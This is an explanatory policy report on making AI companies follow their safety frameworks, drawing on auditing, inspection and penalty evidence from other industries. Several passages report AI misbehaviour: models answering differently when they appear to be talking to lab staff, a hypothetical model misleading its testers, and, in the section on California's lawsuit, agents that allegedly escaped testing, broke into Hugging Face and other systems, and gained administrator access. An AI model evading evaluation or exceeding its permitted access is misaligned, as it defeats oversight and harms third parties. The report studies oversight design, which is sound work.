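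SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing certain employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee monthly on any investigation, and share the reports with their directors at least quarterly.

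These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The criticism of the narrow eligibility seems fair, because the first person to see a model misbehave may well be an engineer who keeps the training computers running or an outside contractor hired to test the model.

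California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is illegal. The engineer could therefore safely tell the state that the company had concealed a reportable incident, but would have much less protection when reporting a danger that didn't break any rule. For example, if a model had begun to mislead its testers in a way that didn't yet meet SB 53's definition of an incident, the company wouldn't have to report it, and the engineer would have no clear protection for doing so.

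## Outside auditors, and who chooses and pays them

An outside auditor can check what a company says about itself without waiting for an employee to speak up. But the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. In an experiment in India, auditors reported much more honestly when factories no longer chose or paid them. Illinois, the first American state to require audits of frontier AI companies, lets each company hire its own auditor.

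### The auditor's conflict of interest

Suppose a dye factory pays an audit firm $1,000 a year to measure the pollution in its waste water. If the auditor reports a violation, the factory can hire someone more lenient next year. The auditor then loses the $1,000 a year it would have earned, and other factories may hear that it is strict. An auditor that takes real readings can also lose business to a rival that invents them and charges less.

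An auditor that lies risks losing its business. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had approved the energy company Enron's books. But this risk deters lying only if somebody is likely to discover the lie.

An audit can also fail without any dishonesty. In July 2011, an audit company hired by Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, scored the farm's packing plant at 96 percent and rated it "superior". Within weeks, people were falling ill with listeria from the farm's melons, and the outbreak killed 33. Investigators for a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2012 that the auditor had noticed the lack of disinfectant in the plant's wash water but still gave the high score. The farm's payment may not have caused the high score,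 because a checklist that treats disinfectant as optional would produce the same result whoever paid.

### What auditors reported in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors working under different rules in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to learn how much it matters who chooses and pays them. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to have an audit every year. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases and sent the results to the state regulator.

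The regulator certified the audit teams and could strike off any auditor who filed false reports. Under the rules, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

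The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
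3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings. They tested for the same pollutants at the same places without warning the plant, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

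Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare two readings of the same pollutant at the same plant. The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit, with 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

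The auditors most likely made up figures that would not attract attention. Honest measurement error would have scattered their readings in both directions. If plants had deliberately kept their pollution just under the limit, the colleges' readings would have shown this too. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39 percent of dust readings in the narrow band below the limit, where the colleges found 14 percent.

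### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because they released less into the water. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the other group. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

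The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many were still above the limit afterwards. These plants also had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, compared with less than 10 percent when it was slightly above. The honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a plant expected them to lead to a severe penalty.

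Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300. Their experiment lasted only two years, and they warned that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers made the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one alone, but they found some evidence about the separate effects.

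| Change | What it was meant to prevent | Evidence of its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A plant replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one | None |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Payment for a good result, and prices too low for real measurements | Extra income alone can't explain the improvement, since the same firms reported differently under the two systems |
| Back-checks | An auditor assuming that nobody will check the readings | Tentative: auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent back-check |
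| Accuracy pay | An auditor saving money by guessing | Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, but something else may have changed at the same time |

The changes also probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, even with back-checks. A government that copied only one of the four changes might therefore get much less than a quarter of the benefit.

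### What makes factory auditors record more violations

Large retailers and brands also send auditors to their suppliers to check pay, working hours and safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all done by one company, at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same supplier over time, so lasting differences between suppliers can't explain their results.

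Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded 8 percent fewer when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded 4 percent fewer when someone on the team had audited the supplier before, perhaps because returning auditors look for the same problems as last time or have become friendly with the managers.

Better-trained teams recorded more violations, about one more for every seven courses that the best-trained member had taken. More experienced teams also recorded more, though each extra year added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no clear difference. All-female teams recorded 6 percent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams recorded 7 percent more. Teams recorded slightly more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

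Payment seems to matter much less here than in Gujarat, possibly because the buyer nearly always decided who would pay, so a supplier that paid could not necessarily shop around for a lenient auditor. The study also had no equivalent of the back-checks, so a longer list of violations might come from a fussier auditor rather than a more accurate one, although missed violations are usually the greater danger. Short and colleagues give the example of a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012, weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

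### Three questions an AI audit can ask

An auditor in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit. The auditor of an AI company could ask any of three questions:

- Did the company follow its safety framework? (compliance)
- Would the framework control the risks if the company followed it? (adequacy)
- Is this particular model safe enough to use or release? (safety)

A company can pass a compliance audit while failing on adequacy and safety. For example, its framework might say, "We will assess major models for biological risks and may consult outside experts." Before releasing a new model, an employee asks it twenty questions about viruses and files the answers, without anyone consulting an expert. The auditor finds the file and passes the company, because twenty questions count as an assessment and "may" makes consulting experts optional. A rival that promised 400 hours of testing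 by specialists would fail the audit if it completed only 380.

The wording in this example is realistic. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) quote Anthropic's framework of the time, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. They warn that reviewing such vague commitments could become a box-ticking exercise. Jensen Farms also did well on a checklist, but an auditor assessing adequacy would have asked whether the checklist should require disinfectant.

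A company can make compliance easier to check by turning each promise into specific tasks. Homewood and colleagues use the example of a promise to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument that the model is safe. The company could name two people to monitor it, hold a meeting about it after each release and review the possible threats every quarter. An auditor could then check a random selection of these tasks. This would show whether the company does what it promised, but somebody would still have to judge whether the tasks are enough.

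Safety is the hardest of the three to audit, partly because a model may behave differently for the auditor. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found in August 2026 that models adapted to who they seemed to be talking to (Krywko 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab.

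### What exists in 2026

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks, and OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further by placing outside evaluators within frontier companies to verify that the companies were slowing down as promised.

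METR, an outside organisation that also evaluates frontier models, has investigated one serious incident, the Hugging Face breach. METR says it takes no money from frontier companies, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. This doesn't show that the investigation was biased, but personal ties can remain even when an auditor refuses company funding.

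Researchers have proposed more systematic reviews, and Homewood and colleagues describe three versions. In the least demanding, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces only that a review took place, which would tell outsiders very little. In the most demanding, the reviewers also interview staff and examine technical systems, and the company delays some of its plans if it has failed to comply in key areas.

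*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader proposal, in which auditors would check a company's compliance with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, led the work. The paper grades audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice. The paper recommends that the leading companies soon move to level 2, where auditors use more confidential information and rely less on what the company says. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

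Only Illinois law requires an audit. From 2028, it will apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will check only compliance, so a company whose framework requires little could pass easily. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists requirements for the auditor's access and for publication, and a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft gives some details.

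| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposal for Anthropic | Similar to that of the company's own risk teams | Outsiders who work inside the company | Evaluators may publish; the company may remove sensitive material, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Most demanding review in Homewood and colleagues | Documents, staff interviews, daily operations and technical systems | An accounting firm and subject experts, preferably with nothing else to sell the company | Public summary, with details for selected outsiders |
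| AVERI's proposal (Brundage and colleagues) | Model internals, training, use of computing power, governance records and staff, depending on the level | Disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods between jobs in industry and auditing | Public summary or redacted report; full report for the board and sometimes regulators |
| Illinois law | Set by the statute | No financial interest in the developer, which hires the auditor | Summary and redacted report within 30 days; also sent to the Attorney General and the state emergency agency |

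The Illinois rule on financial interests should stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but an auditor could still want to be hired again next year. Gujarat's auditors had the same incentive under the old system.

California has passed two laws about AI auditors. One directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards, and the other creates a register and bars unregistered auditors from the work. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Standards, registration and licensing could keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's auditors invented readings even though they were certified. Under Responsible Care, outside certification had no discernible effect on members' emissions.

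Some proposals come closer to what worked in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, which could partly serve the same purpose as back-checks. They also want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could make them less dependent on fees from the companies they assess.

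### Secrets, skills and access

Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. An auditor who studies a company's security learns its weaknesses, and a thief might steal the auditor's notes. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions that other industries already use, such as secure reading rooms, escorted visits and a record of every file the auditor opens.

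The risk also depends on what the auditor is checking. An auditor checking whether a company ran a promised test needs to see the test records and talk to the people who ran it, but probably doesn't need the model's weights. Judging whether the model is safe may require deeper access. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 and discussed ways to verify claims about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights, including cryptographic proofs and secure hardware.

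A shortage of qualified auditors may be harder to fix. Large accounting firms can check whether a company follows its own rules but know little about frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but, as of 2025, had never conducted a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team.

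These experts often move between companies, research groups and governments. Some contributors and advisers to the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives reports of AI incidents. Waiting periods between such jobs would make auditors more independent but reduce the number available. In the first year of the experiment, Gujarat had 42 working audit firms. If only three or four firms could audit a frontier company, random assignment would still stop the company from choosing its auditor. But the same people would soon return, and returning auditors tend to record fewer violations.

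AI auditors also depend on the company for most of what they see. Brundage and colleagues point out that when an assessment uses confidential information, the company can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication. Giving auditors many more documents wouldn't solve this. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than one with none.

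Amodei's proposal would provide that access, but Chiodo fears that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will become too friendly with the staff to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects decisions about what to redact to be political and commercial.

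Dependence on the company would make back-checks less reliable too. In Gujarat, an engineering college could take its own sample from a chimney ten days after the auditor did. A second auditor of an AI company would need the company to supply the same model version, test records and staff. If the company had left embarrassing tests out of its records, both auditors could reach the same wrong conclusion. They would be harder to mislead if they could choose which days' records to read and which engineers to interview, without telling the company in advance.

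## Inspections, penalties and the threat of law

An AI company needs some reason to fear the consequences of misleading its auditor or never hiring one. Regulators in other fields have raised compliance by visiting organisations and checking what they do. Large fines have achieved much less where nobody imposed them, as with the American law on reporting clinical trials. California can fine a frontier AI company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own safety framework, which may be less than the company would gain by releasing a model a day early. When the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied mainly on older, broader laws.

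### When breaking a promise pays

Economists since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) have analysed this choice with a simple condition. An organisation that cares only about money will comply if

C < p × (F + L)

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone detects a breach and penalises it, F is the fine, and L is everything else the organisation would lose, such as customers.

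Suppose a company's framework requires one more month of testing before a release, and the delay would cost $100 million in sales. (That figure is invented, and the true cost would vary greatly between companies and models.) Even if the company were certain to pay SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, the fine alone would outweigh only the sales lost in about seven hours of delay. Forlini reports that The Midas Project alleges OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026. Three maximum fines together would outweigh the sales lost in less than a day of delay.

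Suppose also that a breach has a 20 percent chance of leading to a penalty, and that the company would lose $50 million in business if it were penalised. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| | Chance of a penalty | Fine | Lost business | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | $1 million | $50 million | $10.2 million |
| Detection improves | 80% | $1 million | $50 million | $40.8 million |
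| The fine is ten times larger | 20% | $10 million | $50 million | $12 million |
| The fine is 3 percent of $20 billion in revenue | 20% | $600 million | $50 million | $130 million |
| Many more customers leave | 20% | $1 million | $500 million | $100.2 million |

The company has a financial reason to wait the month only in the last two rows. Increasing the fine tenfold barely matters because the original fine is so small. SB 53 once had that larger maximum of $10 million, but amendments reduced it to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Better detection quadruples the expected loss, and the increase is larger when the company has more to lose. With the $600 million fine, raising the chance of a penalty from 20 to 80 percent would increase the expected loss from $130 million to $520 million.

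The threat of penalties can also come from customers. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply with their standards based partly on how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected customers to impose. An AI company's customers have less reason than those firms' customers to penalise it for skipping a safety test.

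The condition is a simplification. Some managers keep promises because they think they should, and few can know p with any precision. A company can also avoid the calculation by writing a framework that doesn't require the extra month.

### Plants that promised to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when American factories carry out a promise to police themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act. A plant made the promise by joining the Audit Policy, the Environmental Protection Agency's scheme for firms that report their own violations. A plant could send in one report and then stop looking for violations, so Short and Toffel examined which plants went on to improve.

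Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. Frequent inspections raise the chance of detection. Surveillance of competitors could also help, because a manager who sees inspectors at a nearby plant may expect them soon, and because spending on compliance puts a plant at less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to spend too.

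Plants were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. The condition doesn't easily explain this, because it implies that a threat can only help. Short and Toffel's explanation is that enforcement affects whether managers feel obliged to regulate themselves, as well as how much they fear being caught. A manager who volunteers may come to see regular audits as part of running a plant properly, while one who signs up under threat may see signing as a way to be left alone.

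A selection effect could produce the same pattern. Suppose eight of every ten plants that volunteer already have a diligent safety manager, compared with three of every ten that join after a warning. The volunteers would do better even if the warning had no effect on anyone's motives. Which explanation is right may not matter much to a regulator deciding whom to trust, because an unprompted promise is the better sign either way, but it matters more to one deciding whether to send warnings at all.

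Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promise. Toffel and Short's later study of accidental releases also found no clear improvement at plants with recent citations, but it drew on the same policy, so it isn't independent confirmation. Self-regulation therefore seems to work worst at the plants that most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

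For AI, these results favour frequent checks on every company over stronger threats. SB 53 does nearly the opposite, making every large developer liable to a fine but providing for no inspections. Given the finding about competitors, a regulator that closely watched all the frontier companies would weaken the complaint from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan that one company can't hold back while others race ahead. Anthropic adopted its original commitment to pause without a legal threat, which should have been a good sign, but no regulator was checking whether it kept the commitment. One company's case proves little, and AI inspectors would mostly lack standards to check against like the emission limits that air inspectors use.

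### What a visit changes

Inspectors don't usually choose workplaces at random, which makes it hard to tell what inspections achieve. If an inspector visits after an unlucky year, accidents will probably fall anyway. Inspectors also tend to visit dangerous workplaces, which can make inspected workplaces look worse than the rest. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons can therefore be highly inaccurate.

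California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or firm survival.

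The number of recorded injuries fell by much less than their cost, which suggests that inspected firms did not just discourage workers from claiming for minor injuries. Minor claims are cheap, so discouraging them should have reduced the number by more than the cost. The 9 percent fall may understate the full effect of inspections, because the uninspected firms knew they might be inspected too. The study measures only what a visit adds to that general threat.

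Inspectors also have to check whether employers follow their safety plans. RAND blamed the limited impact of California's injury-prevention rule on inspectors who checked only for a written plan. Suppose an inspector visits one workplace in fifty each year and looks beyond the written plan in one visit out of four. An employer with a plan that nobody follows then has a 1 in 200 chance each year of having its practice examined. The regulator could raise those odds by changing what its inspectors look at before hiring more of them.

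SB 53 makes the same mistake easy. Every large developer publishes its framework, so a state official can check from a desk that it exists, but would have to ask someone inside the company whether staff ran the promised tests.

### Planning laws with little punishment behind them

Some duties have worked with little threat of enforcement. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied 14 American states that began, mostly during the 1990s, to require factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. The laws didn't specify what factories had to change or how much pollution they had to cut, and some didn't require factories to carry out their plans.

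Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at plants in states with planning laws with changes at plants elsewhere. Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by nearly 30 percent relative to the others, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place. The gains lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

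In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a duty to plan gives factories little reason to make further changes once they have made the ones that save them money. The fading fits this explanation, though Bennear's data don't show what managers were thinking. The figures also come from the plants' own reports. They measure chemicals by weight, so a large reduction in a mild chemical could hide a small increase in a dangerous one. States that pass such laws may also put pressure on polluters in other ways.

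Bennear's result gives little reason to expect that a duty to plan would by itself make an AI company delay a popular product.

### A fine that nobody imposed

Under American law on clinical trials, the duty is clear, breaches are public and the penalty is large, but officials don't use it. Since 2007, the sponsors of many trials of drugs and medical devices have had to post a summary of their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government database, usually within a year of collecting the main data. If sponsors post only their successes, doctors will think treatments work better than they do. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, since raised for inflation, and lets agencies withhold grant money from researchers who don't report.

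In *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), Monique Anderson and colleagues identified 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and that the law on reporting results very probably covered. Sponsors had reported results for 13.4 percent of these trials within a year of their ending, and for 38.3 percent by late September 2013. Companies reported results within a year for 17 percent of their trials, while universities and other sponsors outside industry and the National Institutes of Health did so for less than 6 percent. Some of the delays were legal, because a sponsor can ask to postpone reporting while a product is awaiting approval.

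A detailed rule that took effect in January 2017 clarified which trials the law covered. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre then checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the new rule, in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results* (2020). Sponsors had reported 40.9 percent on time and 63.8 percent overall. The typical trial's results arrived about two months late. Sponsors that ran many trials did better than those that ran few, which suggests that capacity mattered, since a large company can employ someone to file results while a hospital researcher has to fit the task around other work. The clearer rule may also have helped, although the two studies chose their trials differently.

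The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can impose the fines, sent its first formal notice of noncompliance to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By then, the FDA had sent a few dozen preliminary letters to sponsors, and most recipients had responded by supplying what was missing. By the end of 2024, it had not announced any fines. The duty and the fines remain law in 2026.

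The design of the penalty gives sponsors a reason to wait. The daily fine starts only if a sponsor hasn't reported within 30 days of receiving a notice. A sponsor can therefore do nothing until the notice arrives, report within 30 days, and owe at most a single initial penalty of about $10,000. The expected loss from the daily fine is then zero, however large the fine is.

A sponsor is penalised only if someone notices the breach and an official then acts. Goldacre's group runs a public website that lists overdue trials by sponsor, so breaches were noticed, but officials did not act on them. The response to the preliminary letters suggests that many sponsors were disorganised or busy, not defiant. If so, the FDA could have obtained thousands more results at little cost by sending more letters, though it may have written first to the sponsors it thought most likely to reply.

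SB 53 has some of the same weaknesses. The Midas Project can see that a system card lacks a risk tier, but only the Attorney General can sue over it. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

### Peer review with a regulator behind it

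The American nuclear power industry polices itself more than most industries do. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at each station. The team watches people work, interviews them and grades the station. The public doesn't see the grades, but INPO presents them to the industry's chief executives at their meetings, so the head of a company with a badly run station hears its grade in front of peers.

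INPO can't fine a company or close a reactor, but the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can shut a plant.

Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), shows how much depended on the regulator's power to shut a plant down. INPO warned the Philadelphia Electric Company for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, but the company did too little. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Embarrassment in front of other chief executives hadn't been enough, but the board had a strong reason to listen once the plant was closed and losing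 money every day.

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer after 1980, which fits the view that INPO improved safety. But the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators already had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns because an idle reactor earns nothing, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

AI companies would find this system hard to copy. When INPO began, most electricity companies had a local monopoly, so a utility lost nothing by teaching another how to run a safer plant. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, but noted that oil companies compete and guard their technology. AI companies do the same. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share research and good practice, not to inspect one another.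 American regulators also have no power to close a frontier developer's data centre over a bad grade from its peers.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after its models broke into Hugging Face. His office had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

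The central accusation in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had them. The state alleges that:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections when it tested experimental models, though it had said that these tests took place under strict control and constant oversight.
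- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.
- It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.
- It failed to comply with its own internal policies.
- Its agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.
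- It admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

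The two sides also disagree about how open the company has been. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The main outside investigation, by METR and Redwood Research, was also narrow. Mission Local reports that it covered 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, and that the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to find out what happened after a publicised attack, the chance of detecting a less visible breach is probably low.

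### Why the state turned to older laws

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. A claim that OpenAI had failed to report the attack would have been weak, because a state official had already said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold.

SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own framework, and that duty doesn't depend on the reporting threshold. But to win such a claim, the state would have to show which document was legally binding and what its disputed wording required. It would then collect at most $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. These differences probably explain why he chose the older laws.

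The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, including statements likely to deceive the public. This could matter a great deal for self-administered duties. A company's voluntary safety policy may lie outside SB 53, but if the company tells customers that it follows the policy and it doesn't, the state can call the statement deceptive. (Because the law also covers practices that other statutes make unlawful, a breach of SB 53 could in principle support such a claim too.)

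Its penalties are capped at $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large because courts can count a great many violations. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. That came to $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications. A court might count far fewer violations in OpenAI's case, since safety policies have a smaller audience than advertising, but the number could still affect the total more than the cap does.

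The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, and the usual remedy is an order to remove it. California's courts accepted this theory in a case against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but an Orange County judge rejected it in a 2021 case against makers of opioid painkillers. Bonta has to persuade a court that badly supervised tests endanger the public at large, but the best-documented victim so far is a single company.

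The suit could discourage disclosure. If a company can be sued for overstating its safeguards, its lawyers may advise it to describe them vaguely or not at all. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, but it was OpenAI that revealed, five days later, whose models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't while reporting stays mostly voluntary. California could offer AI companies terms like those of the Audit Policy without excusing everything they disclose.

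### Europe's new powers

The European Union has the largest fines. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could therefore face the $600 million fine in the table above. That fine was large enough to make a month's delay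 worthwhile even with a 20 percent chance of a penalty. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or refusing access to a model, which should make an investigation like California's harder to resist.

European law also makes it harder for a company to escape a penalty by promising less. Makers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, whatever their own frameworks say. A company that doesn't sign the EU's Code of Practice still has these duties.

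These powers are only four months old, and the American clinical-trial law shows that a fine can achieve little if it isn't used. They also have a gap similar to the one in SB 53, because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act didn't cover the unreleased model that helped to attack Hugging Face at the time.

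## Design features that would improve follow-through on AI safety frameworks

No frontier AI law yet has all the features that have helped self-administered duties work elsewhere. Europe has large penalties and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but the American laws let each company decide most of what it promises. Companies and legislatures could add many of the missing features without waiting for better science, although each feature has a drawback and some of the drawbacks have no good remedy.

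### Ten features

Each of these features addresses a cause of failure in other industries or in the AI companies' own record.

1. A specific, dated and observable duty. A company that promises to "assess major models" can argue about every word. If it promises to run four named tests at least 14 days before a release and publish the dated results, outsiders can see whether it did.
2. A named officer with authority to stop a release. Safety staff who can only advise may lose to a deadline.
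3. A fixed-format record of each safeguard. If every company fills in the same boxes for every model, an empty box stands out. New York City had no such record for hiring software, so it couldn't tell exempt employers from those ignoring the law.
4. An outsider who decides whether a threshold or exemption applies. OpenAI and xAI each explained what their rules left out only once they had a model that the rules might have covered.
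5. Independently assigned auditors. Gujarat's auditors reported far more honestly under a package of changes that included random assignment.
6. Unannounced checks. A company can tidy its records before a visit it expects.
7. Penalties scaled to revenue. A frontier company might earn more than SB 53's maximum fine by releasing a model a day early.
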